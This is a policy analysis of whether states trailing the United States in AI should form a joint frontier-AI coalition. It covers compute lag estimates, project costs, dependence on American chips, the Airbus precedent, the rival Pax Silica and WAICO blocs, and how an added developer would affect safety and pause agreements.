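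China provides a rough test of the formula. It has 10% of the world's compute and the United States has 72%, so by the formula China should be about 15 months behind, but the usual estimate is about seven. One reason is that Chinese developers copy American models. Another is that the formula compares compute, not the quality of models. If methods improve each year and both sides use the latest ones, a follower can match the leader's old model with less compute than the leader needed at the time. If better methods triple what the same compute can achieve each year, *g* is effectively 15 instead of 5, and a state with a tenth of the leader's compute is 10 months behind instead of 17.

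### What breaks the formula

The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. The table gives the lag in months at three rates.

| Coalition's share of the leader's compute | Fivefold growth a year | 2.5-fold | 1.25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 17 | 30 | 124 |
| One quarter | 10 | 18 | 75 |
| One third | 8 | 14 | 59 |
| One half | 5 | 9 | 37 |

Growth in training compute could well slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach their maximum useful length, about nine months, around 2027. Once the top labs use most of the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's total AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

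With a lag of 59 months, the leader would still have only three times as much compute. The lag is that long because the leader's own compute is growing slowly, and slower growth would make it easier to catch up. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise almost thirtyfold in that time, so a site designed to match today's frontier would be badly out of date when it opened. If it grew 1.25-fold a year, it would rise by only 60%.

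Europe 2031 describes an ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share of world compute from 5% to 15% by 2031. The American share would then be roughly 60%, so Europe would have a quarter as much. But American companies would own some of the data centres in Europe, and a coalition could not count on using them.

The coalition's lag also depends on how efficiently its methods use compute. If it has a third of the leader's compute, its lag rises from 8 months to 13 if it needs twice as much compute as the leader to get the same result, and falls to 3 months if it needs half as much. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want the coalition to bet on new approaches, for example to reasoning and reliability, rather than try to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money.

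In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that this would be enough. He thinks a lab with more compute and talent would probably find any new approach first. He also considers the low training costs reported for Chinese models misleading, because they leave out the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek does show that a developer with fewer chips can make up some of the difference, but a coalition cannot plan on having better ideas than its richest competitors.

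The greatest threat to the formula is AI that speeds up the leader's own research. Globaia summarises an October 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

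Suppose the leader's AI doubles the efficiency of its methods each year, and the coalition cannot copy the improvements. Even if the coalition's compute stayed at a third of the leader's, it would go from 8 months behind to 13 in two years, and each month of lag would represent more progress than before. The coalition's AI would also speed up its research, but by less as long as its models were weaker than the leader's.

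### What a serious attempt would cost

Leicht estimates that a project to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. He admits that his figures could be far off, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Keeping public support, for example through energy subsidies | 80 |
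| Salaries and recruitment | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies in member countries | 25 |
| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The chips would give the project about as much compute as one major American lab has scheduled. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launching. The yearly cost would be about a sixth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Leicht's estimate is far higher than the blueprint's because he includes several years of research, staff who would otherwise earn American salaries, and what he calls bribes to keep voters' support.

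Governments have not come close to the sum Leicht estimates. At a conference in December 2026, 80 companies presented about 30 European technology projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, less than 1% of that sum, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Mistral and ASML also promised there to build computing capacity together. Canada has separately announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

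Leicht sees a frontier project as the only complete protection if frontier AI becomes decisive and Washington becomes unreliable, but he concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He doubts that cautious governments would stake their finances on a technology they still consider speculative, and he thinks a cheaper version would be pointless.

Brookings is more hopeful about joint action, but not about matching the leader. It estimates that even an effort focused on AI for robots and factories would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Europe is rich enough to borrow more, but every member state must agree to major changes to the EU budget. A Forethought newsletter advises trailing states against developing frontier AI at all, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

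Abecassis and colleagues reply that the investment "is not all-or-nothing". A project that fell short of the frontier would still attract talent, produce useful data and help governments use AI. These benefits are real, but most of them would also come from a smaller programme that did not aim for the frontier, so they do not justify spending $500 billion unless the project has a fair chance of reaching it.

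### Dependence on American chips

A joint project to end its members' dependence on American AI would have to start by buying American chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and much of the rest comes from Google and Amazon. China could not supply enough chips to replace American ones. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

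If the United States cut off new chips, the coalition's compute would stop growing. By the formula, the coalition would then fall one month further behind each month.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a US block on chip sales by withholding lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian states had joined, memory chips. Nvidia needs these inputs, so it would have reason to lobby for the project. The members would ask only for chip sales to continue, and the US government might accept that demand if it did not expect the project to succeed.

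This could work for a while. But Washington would have the most reason to stop the sales once the project started to succeed, which is also when the coalition would need the most new chips. Leicht doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and without them the shield would lose South Korea's memory chips.

Brookings warns that using these supplies as weapons would invite the confrontation a coalition should avoid. It suggests stockpiling chips, supporting manufacturers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, and designing chips to run AI models in factories. It concedes that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute. Stockpiled chips also lose value quickly, because a dollar buys about 49% more AI chip performance each year.

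The project would also need American software. AI agents already write much of the code at frontier labs, and the best agents are American. Leicht notes that Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival models. Until the project had good agents of its own, its researchers would work more slowly than their competitors.

### Joint decisions and shared secrets

Delays leave a coalition further behind when the frontier moves quickly. The EU announced its gigafactory funding in February 2025, and the first sites may open almost three and a half years later. If current trends continue, frontier training compute will grow more than 200-fold in that time. Brookings attributes the delay to rivalry over which country will host the computers, whose company will lead and who will pay.

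Proposals for faster decisions mostly separate politics from research. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the project but leave its appointed leaders free to run it. Brookings would require a supermajority for major spending, so that no single member could dominate or hold out for a better deal. Leicht proposes structuring the project like a private AI company and having each government appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. These arrangements could speed up daily work, but governments would still first have to agree on the project's budget and sites.

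Sharing secrets also becomes riskier as a coalition adds members, even if the risk of a leak from any one state is tolerable. As a made-up example, if each of nine members had an independent 5% chance of leaking something important each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 37%.

The project could reduce this risk by keeping its most valuable work in a few places. The blueprint already recommends a small number of core sites, to bring enough researchers together, but each member wants a site of its own. Members could keep sensitive data at home and still contribute to shared training. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, French and British institutions are developing a method for this together. The method protects the data, but not the weights of the finished model.

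Leaks would probably harm a coalition less while it was behind, because the leading developers would have little to learn from it. The harm would grow as the coalition approached the frontier. Evidence of poor security would also give Washington a good argument for refusing to sell the coalition chips.

### How Airbus caught up

Supporters of pooling often cite Airbus, as Taylor and Tan (2025) do in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build an airliner together because no single European manufacturer could compete with Boeing. The A300 entered service in 1974. In 2003, 34 years after the agreement, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. American trade officials later estimated that Airbus had received about $18 billion in subsidised financing between 1968 and 2006. European governments replied that much of this was loans,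 which Airbus repaid from its sales.

The coalition caught up, but it had more time than an AI project would have. Airlines buy the same aircraft design for decades, so a good design can still sell well if it arrives several years late. An AI model that arrives two years late competes with far better ones. Leicht's plan is also far more expensive, at $125 billion a year. The American figure averages less than half a billion dollars a year, though in older dollars that were worth more.

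Airbus's history is more encouraging about dependence on American suppliers. General Electric, an American company, was willing to supply engines for the first A300s even though Airbus was Boeing's rival. Nvidia would also like a wider range of customers. But the US government did not regard airliners as a threat to national security, and it might see a rival frontier model as one.

Brookings draws a lesson about organisation from Airbus and Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud and data infrastructure. Airbus had a company with its own balance sheet, a product it was responsible for delivering, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no such product, and after years of work it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A joint AI project that avoided Gaia-X's mistakes could still be too slow to keep pace.

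### Following by imitation

Matching an old model gets cheaper every year. At the current rate of improvement in chips, the compute for a $1 billion training run would cost about $300 million three years later, even with the same methods. Better methods reduce the cost further. Stanford HAI notes that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

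At fivefold annual growth in training compute, a coalition that accepts being a year behind needs only a fifth of the leader's compute, so it pays about a fifth as much for each run. But to stay only a year behind, it needs five times as much compute the following year, so its bill grows as fast as the leader's.

A coalition could follow the leader even more cheaply by downloading an open model and adapting it for its own hospitals or factories. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that many countries will have less at stake in the race to build the most advanced models if open models and fast followers remain competitive. It describes a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which could work only if middle powers agreed on standards and bought jointly.

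The leader can make imitation harder by keeping its best models private. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of open models as these become more dangerous. Leicht adds that if followers cannot use a model, they cannot train on its outputs or even tell what it can do. If the leader's companies kept each model internal for six months and copying it then took four more, a follower that relied on copying would always be at least 10 months behind. The best open models today are Chinese, and China could also stop publishing them.

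Leicht thinks building a fast follower is the wrong response to the danger of losing access. If Washington cuts off access to frontier models, the follower cannot see what to copy, and a second-rate model does not protect its owner. If Washington keeps access open, the members would do better to save money by buying American models.

This leaves out intermediate cases, in which the United States might cut off access for a few weeks, as it did in June 2026, or sell allies an older model at a high price. A country with a decent model of its own could keep essential services running and resist a bad bargain. Leicht accepts that fast followers weaken American leverage a little and are useful for work with sensitive data. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends combining domestic models below the frontier with several deals to import the best ones.

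### Specialising instead of catching up

A coalition could also stop trying to keep pace in models and specialise in ways that make it hard to do without. Chatham House favours this approach and adds that countries should block foreign takeovers of the companies involved and trade those companies' products for guaranteed access to advanced models. Forethought suggests building secure data centres for American AI companies on similar terms, or buying large stakes in those companies.

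Brookings favours AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology. European governments and other public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they committed some of that money in advance, suppliers would have customers before they had a finished product, as Airbus did. Progress would be slow even in these areas. Noetra, the Japanese project Brookings would build on, plans its main robotics model for around 2030, and China is already strong in robotics.

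Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider which strategies would suit futures that differ in the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Controlling a chokepoint helps in almost every case, and helps most when progress is fast and the gap is large. A joint frontier model would also be most valuable then, but hardest to build, because the leader would be moving quickly and guarding its methods.

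Both strategies depend on the same bargaining power. If the members threaten to withhold lithography machines to keep getting chips for their own project, they cannot easily use the same threat to obtain American models. A coalition that aims for the frontier would therefore risk both its money and its best alternative, which is access to American models.

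## Whether trailing states should form a coalition without the leader

If one country looks likely to build superintelligence first, other countries can ally with it in return for some control over what the system does. An ally might ask the leader to train the AI to respect the ally's sovereignty, and to let inspectors check this. It might ask for the same models the leader's own government uses, so that the difference in power never becomes extreme. It might also ask to see users' requests to the system and veto dangerous ones. An ally with none of these protections would be at the leader's mercy. Most of the protections require staff who can judge how an AI was trained, so a country that wants them needs an AI safety institute before it starts bargaining.

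More countries would seek such alliances as the likely winner became clearer. Countries that had backed a rival might find it too late to switch, and would then have reason to slow the winner down.

The largest possible alliance would be a single global project that included most countries and advanced at a pace most of them accepted. It would end the race and could greatly reduce the risk of human extinction. But most governments do not yet seem to take the prospect of superintelligence within a decade seriously, so they are unlikely to create such a project soon. Trailing states that do not want to rely on the leader's mercy and cannot wait for a global project could form a coalition of their own.

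### The argument for going ahead

The case for a trailing coalition has four premises:

- The leader may stay out.
- If the trailing states work separately, they will fall further behind.
- A joint effort would keep some advanced AI in hands other than the leader's.
- That AI would insure the members against being cut off, and would give the leader a reason to negotiate.

The United States may well stay out, since it has so far accepted only measures that don't reduce its lead. In November 2026, China's ambassador to the United States publicly invited the country to join China's AI organisation, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Trump opposed global AI rules at the summit that followed.

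Separate efforts are also falling behind. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere has struggled to keep pace with the American leaders. In April it announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and a major Aleph Alpha shareholder promised $600 million, about 1% of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The partnership shows that companies can pool their work across borders without a treaty, but also that a joint effort can fall behind. Most trailing states can buy American models, so the failure of their own models matters only if they need a domestic one.

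Chinese open models already put some advanced AI outside the leader's control. A trailing coalition would add a model that its members controlled and perhaps trusted more. This would matter to a defence ministry, but much less to a company that wants software to sort invoices.

The insurance is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the members see a 10% chance each year that Washington will cut them off for the whole year. Leicht's frontier project would cost about $125 billion a year, so it would have to reduce the loss in a cut-off year by $1.25 trillion to justify its cost, which would be difficult. A programme costing $5 billion a year would have to reduce the loss by only $50 billion, which would be fairly easy. In both cases, the reduction is how much better off the members would be with the coalition's model than with the best replacement,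 which would probably be a Chinese open model.

The calculation leaves out bargaining power. The leader might be less likely to cut off a coalition that has a good model, and a narrower gap can make the leader willing to bargain. Britain's nuclear programme, for example, helped it regain American cooperation. But a model far behind the frontier would give the leader little reason to negotiate.

### Balancing against the leader or siding with it

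Political scientists call it balancing when states ally against the strongest power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that great powers in Europe often allied against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it.

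Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to the leaders' aims. Sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, so they were less threatening. American AI companies also want customers abroad. If the pattern holds for AI, a growing American lead would make a trailing coalition less likely to form, even though its members would have more to fear.

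The comparison is limited because European states could still form a coalition after a conqueror had attacked one of them, whereas other states might not learn how a state with superintelligence would use its power until they could no longer resist. The study also covers great powers, and most trailing states are smaller. Small states have even more reason to side with the leader, because they add little to a coalition against it.

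*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower violated its sovereignty.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an 80% chance that the patron then wins, and an 80% chance that it respects its ally afterwards. The ally's wager on its patron would then have about a 58% chance of success. A coalition of trailing states would mainly affect the last of the three probabilities. If its bargaining power raised that probability to 90%, the overall chance of success would rise to about 65%.

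Siding with a superpower looks better if AI progress is slower and the ally can still bargain. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment as one of four strategies for middle powers, in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security. The United Arab Emirates aligned from a strong position, offering money and energy. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models. Chatham House thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for states that face acute threats or have little technical capacity. It also warns that junior partners have few options if their patron's priorities change, and may lose access to the other superpower's technology.

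*Brokerage in the Black Box* finds that South Korea, Singapore and India avoid choosing sides by delaying decisions, aligning with different powers on different issues and acting as go-betweens. They might join a coalition of trailing states but continue to hedge in this way, which would make them unreliable partners in a dispute with Washington.

### How a coalition could come apart

A leader can break up a coalition with smaller offers by approaching its members one at a time. Suppose nine states form a coalition whose value to each member equals the number of members. The leader must offer the first state slightly more than 9 to leave. The coalition is then worth 8 to each remaining member, so the next state requires slightly more than 8, and the last requires slightly more than 1. The nine offers total a little over 45, compared with 81 if the leader had to match the full value of 9 for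 every member.

The leader could pay even less if each state expects the others to leave. Each would then accept anything above 1, and the leader could win over all nine for a little over 9. A penalty for leaving would help hold the coalition together. If each member had paid a deposit worth 3 that it would forfeit by leaving, winning them over one by one would cost 72 instead of 45.

The members may also distrust one another. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Both countries would be important members of almost any trailing coalition.

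Liu favours small groups whose members supply different parts of a product. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different components of the optical links used with AI chips. Chatham House also thinks small groups can coordinate more easily, and suggests that Nordic countries could invest together in data centres. It says sharing works best when states face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline. However, a small, united group may not have enough money to build a frontier model, and a group that does may not stay together.

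### How Washington and Beijing recruit

The United States has been recruiting the likely members of a trailing coalition for a year. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The table shows when some signatories joined, based on reports from Hudson Institute (2026), Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

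| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| By late January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| By late June 2026 | European Commission, Netherlands, Germany, Greece |

Six of the eight countries that Forethought would invite into a joint project are on this list, including all four it chose for their role in the chip industry. To threaten an embargo, a trailing coalition would have to recruit from the American group.

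The attractions differ by country. Bloomberg describes India's signature as a sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a turbulent year. The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre for electronics manufacturing and expects to sign by the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Activists there object that the first hub could displace farmers and fishing communities. Joining may thus benefit a country's industry or diplomats while harming other citizens, which could make some memberships less secure than they look.

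The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington finds a fragmented Europe easier to manage, and that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position. But the European Commission joined alongside individual member states, so Washington has not simply bypassed the Commission.

Ten Pax Silica states, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the announcement, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, security and the adoption of AI. None of them covers control over American models. The signatories may gain investment and a more reliable supply of technology, but they do not yet have a say over the technology that could give the United States power over them.

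Membership in Pax Silica does not stop a state from pressing for limits on AI. The EU supported the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models in September, three months after the Commission joined. But Washington is also asking its partners to make commitments on regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries have signed a declaration favouring growth over strict AI rules. Those countries would find it awkward to join a coalition that limited AI.

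China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has grown just as quickly. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan were among the 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Two weeks later Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Georgia, Tanzania and others signed too, Fudan University (2026) reported. By 12 August the organisation had 38 founders.

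WAICO offers its members a more equal vote than any plan for a joint project with the United States. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Sytnik explains that each member has one vote and that the council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, any 26 could overrule China. But the organisation covers only civilian AI, and a council vote gives members no say over Chinese models or chips. Sytnik adds that WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai, that it has no independent scientific body, and that the agreement does not limit the share of funding that may come from one donor.

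China trails the United States, so WAICO is in a sense already a coalition without the leader. But its stated purpose is to spread and govern AI, and it does not plan a joint frontier model or a limit on training. It also lacks the countries that make chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country has joined. The rivalry between WAICO and Pax Silica is useful to a state such as Kazakhstan, because it gives each group a reason to offer more. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and in August was still considering an invitation from WAICO, according to Sytnik.

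### What another developer would do to safety

China is about seven months behind the leader, so a coalition a year behind would not reduce the time the leader can spend on safety. A coalition five months behind would reduce it by two months.

A coalition would complicate a pause even if it were far behind. If the United States and China both stopped for a year, a coalition that had been a year behind the United States could catch up, so the coalition would have to stop too. Adding a third party makes an agreement less likely to hold. If each party has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do falls from 81% with two parties to 73% with three.

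The coalition could also lose control of its own AI. If each project had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, adding a third project would raise the total risk from just under 10% to about 14%. A follower's risk may be lower than 5%, since the leader has already used similar models and found some of their faults. But Abecassis and colleagues want a trailing coalition to bet on untried approaches, which would lose much of this advantage.

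In the Vassal's Wager example, a coalition that made the leader treat others better raised the chance of a good outcome from 58% to 65%. If the extra competition also reduced the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 80%, the chance of a good outcome would fall back to 58%. A coalition should therefore treat a small increase in the risk of catastrophe as a serious drawback, even if forming it greatly improves its members' bargaining position.

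Besides restricting chips or models, the United States could respond to a coalition by treating the project as a security risk and sharing less with its members' intelligence services. Retaliating with an equipment embargo would help China, so member governments that would much rather see the United States win should hesitate to impose one.

For a small part of the price of a frontier project, the members could instead protect power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted hacking. Britain and France could also use the money to make their nuclear forces harder to disable, which would protect them against the worst uses of a leading country's power even without a frontier model.

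### Promising in advance to slow down

A coalition could reduce the danger by promising to slow down if the leader does. It might publish a limit on training compute, promise to respect it as long as the leader does, and invite American inspectors into its data centres. The leader could then slow down without losing ground to the coalition. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, this assurance could be enough to make restraint the better choice.

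The coalition's dependence on American chips would make its promise more believable, because Washington could cut off chip sales if the coalition broke it, though the dependence is a weakness in almost every other respect.

The offer has two weaknesses. The leader worries mainly about China, so a promise from Europe and Japan would persuade it to slow down only if China made one too. A mutual slowdown would also leave the leader ahead and the members dependent on it, so they would probably want something in return, such as access to its models. Asking for too much might make the offer useless. Still, a coalition that is far behind would give up almost nothing by making the promise, and would find it easier to make then than when it was about to catch up.

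Supporters can also argue that a coalition would reduce the number of developers by replacing several national projects with one. This holds only if the members would otherwise each have tried to reach the frontier, and most show no sign of doing so.

To avoid provoking the United States, a coalition could leave membership open to it and promise not to withhold supplies unless it first cut off chips or models. The coalition could also spend in stages, beginning by testing models and buying access together, and starting a frontier project only if the United States became less reliable. But because data centres take long to build, members would have to secure sites and electricity early to keep that option open.

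### Guaranteed access to the leader's models

Trailing states could use their bargaining power to obtain the leader's models. Chatham House recommends written agreements that set out what each side owes and when the leader may suspend access. It also advises governments to reserve money and arrange other suppliers in case the agreement fails.

The strongest guarantee would be a copy of the model on the buyer's own territory. Suppose the United States let its allies keep its newest model in their data centres and then cut them off. Their copy would match the frontier on that day and fall one month further behind every month. A coalition model that was always 20 months behind would overtake it only after 20 months. A local copy would therefore protect the allies very well against a short cutoff, and would cost far less than a frontier project.

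Washington might refuse to let allies host a copy of the model because a foreign data centre could leak it to China. It could reduce this risk by keeping the key that unlocks the model, but then it could also lock the allies out, so the copy would not protect them from losing access. The two sides could compromise on an older model. The allies would do well to accept one that was, say, six months old, since it would still be slightly ahead of the best Chinese open models.

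Access to the leader's AI services would not solve the larger problem of domination. Forethought warns that the United States could produce as much as 99% of the world's output once its companies build superintelligence. A country might then have excellent AI services and still have no influence over the state that supplies them.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Trailing states could also try to stop every country, including the leader, from building superintelligence. Under one design, members would refuse to sell AI hardware to states outside the agreement or to buy AI services from them. If a state continued dangerous research, members would move from stricter export controls to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence. Members would impose each penalty jointly, so that the leader could not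 easily single out one of them for retaliation.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's output and the world's population. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada together could meet the output threshold but not the population threshold, so they would need a very populous partner such as India. India has already signed both Pax Silica declarations.

Each new member would put countries outside the coalition at a greater disadvantage. If either China or the United States joined, the other would face isolation from most of the world economy. Either superpower could therefore put pressure on the other by joining, which is the design's most attractive feature.

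But a leader that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous losses to get it first. It could also threaten members one at a time. Heavy penalties for leaving would help, though a government would probably keep to such an agreement only if it believed the race threatened its country's existence. Few governments have acted as though they believe this. The agreement would cost less to set up than a frontier project and would add no new developer, but it would provoke the leader far more.

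### Shared control of compute

A more ambitious alternative is an international organisation that would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites and supervise everything its members did there. It would develop AI jointly and share the results. If about 30% of the members objected to a project, they could switch off its computers. With nine members, any three could do this, which would protect small states but also let a minority stop the work.

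Membership would be open, so a few European states could begin and others could join later. The European Coal and Steel Community suggests that such a coalition could form quickly. France proposed it in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty in April 1951, and its common market was working by 1953. Outsiders might take much longer to join, however, as Britain did not become a member until 1973.

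Without the United States, the organisation would control too little compute to supervise frontier AI development, and it would do little to protect its members against a leader that stays out. Its members could still show that shared control works, and they would have a design ready if a crisis changed minds in Washington or Beijing.

### A coalition six months behind

Suppose the trailing states could form a coalition only six months behind the leader. If training compute grows fivefold a year and both sides use equally good methods, the coalition would need about 45% as much compute as the leader. If time horizons double every four months, the leader's models could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the coalition's could.

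The coalition's model would be only about a month ahead of the best Chinese open models, so members would be paying mainly for a model they controlled and for bargaining power. They would have plenty of bargaining power, because the coalition would have replaced China as the leader's nearest rival.

States in this position should form a coalition and at the same time offer the leader a mutual slowdown. Without the offer, the coalition would cut the leader's time for safety work from seven months to six, and further if it kept catching up. Its members should also expect Washington to take them seriously enough to retaliate. No group of American allies is close to this position today, and getting there would probably require money on the scale Leicht describes.

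### A coalition two years behind

Under the same assumptions, a coalition two years behind would need only 4% of the leader's compute. With the same doubling time, the leader's models could handle tasks 64 times as long as the coalition's model could. Even the Chinese open models would handle tasks about 19 times as long, so the coalition's model would be poor insurance for most purposes. It would also give the leader no reason to bargain.

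The states should still organise, but they should not spend heavily on building a frontier model. They could buy access together, test models, adapt open ones and agree on how to use their control over chipmaking equipment. None of this would reduce the time the leader has for safety work, and the US government might even welcome some of it. This is closest to the position of Europe and Japan today.

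Forming a coalition without the leader would make more sense if AI progress were slower. If time horizons doubled only once a year, the leader's models could handle tasks four times as long as a two-year-old model could, and the older model would still be useful. The coalition would then have time to improve its methods and build its own industry, as Airbus did.

### A leader whose AI does most of its research

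*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the state with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research four times as fast, while a coalition six months behind continues at the old pace. After one year, the leader has made four years of progress at the old pace and the coalition has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to three and a half years. If AI also doubles the coalition's pace, the gap still grows to two and a half years.

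A new frontier project would be too late in this case, because the leader might get many years ahead while the coalition was still building its data centre. An embargo would also come late. In Sytsma's model, even the strongest package of restrictions rarely stopped a leader whose research advances were speeding up further research.

The coalition's bargaining power would come from whatever the leader still needed, such as replacement parts for its chip factories or help keeping China from attacking its data centres. A rival facing certain defeat might strike first, so the leader could value allies that helped to reassure that rival. In return, the coalition should ask for protections that would be hard to withdraw later, such as inspections of how the leader trains its AI, shared off-switches and copies of the leader's models on members' territory. It would get better terms if it asked before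 the leader's AI took over AI research, while the leader was still unsure of winning.
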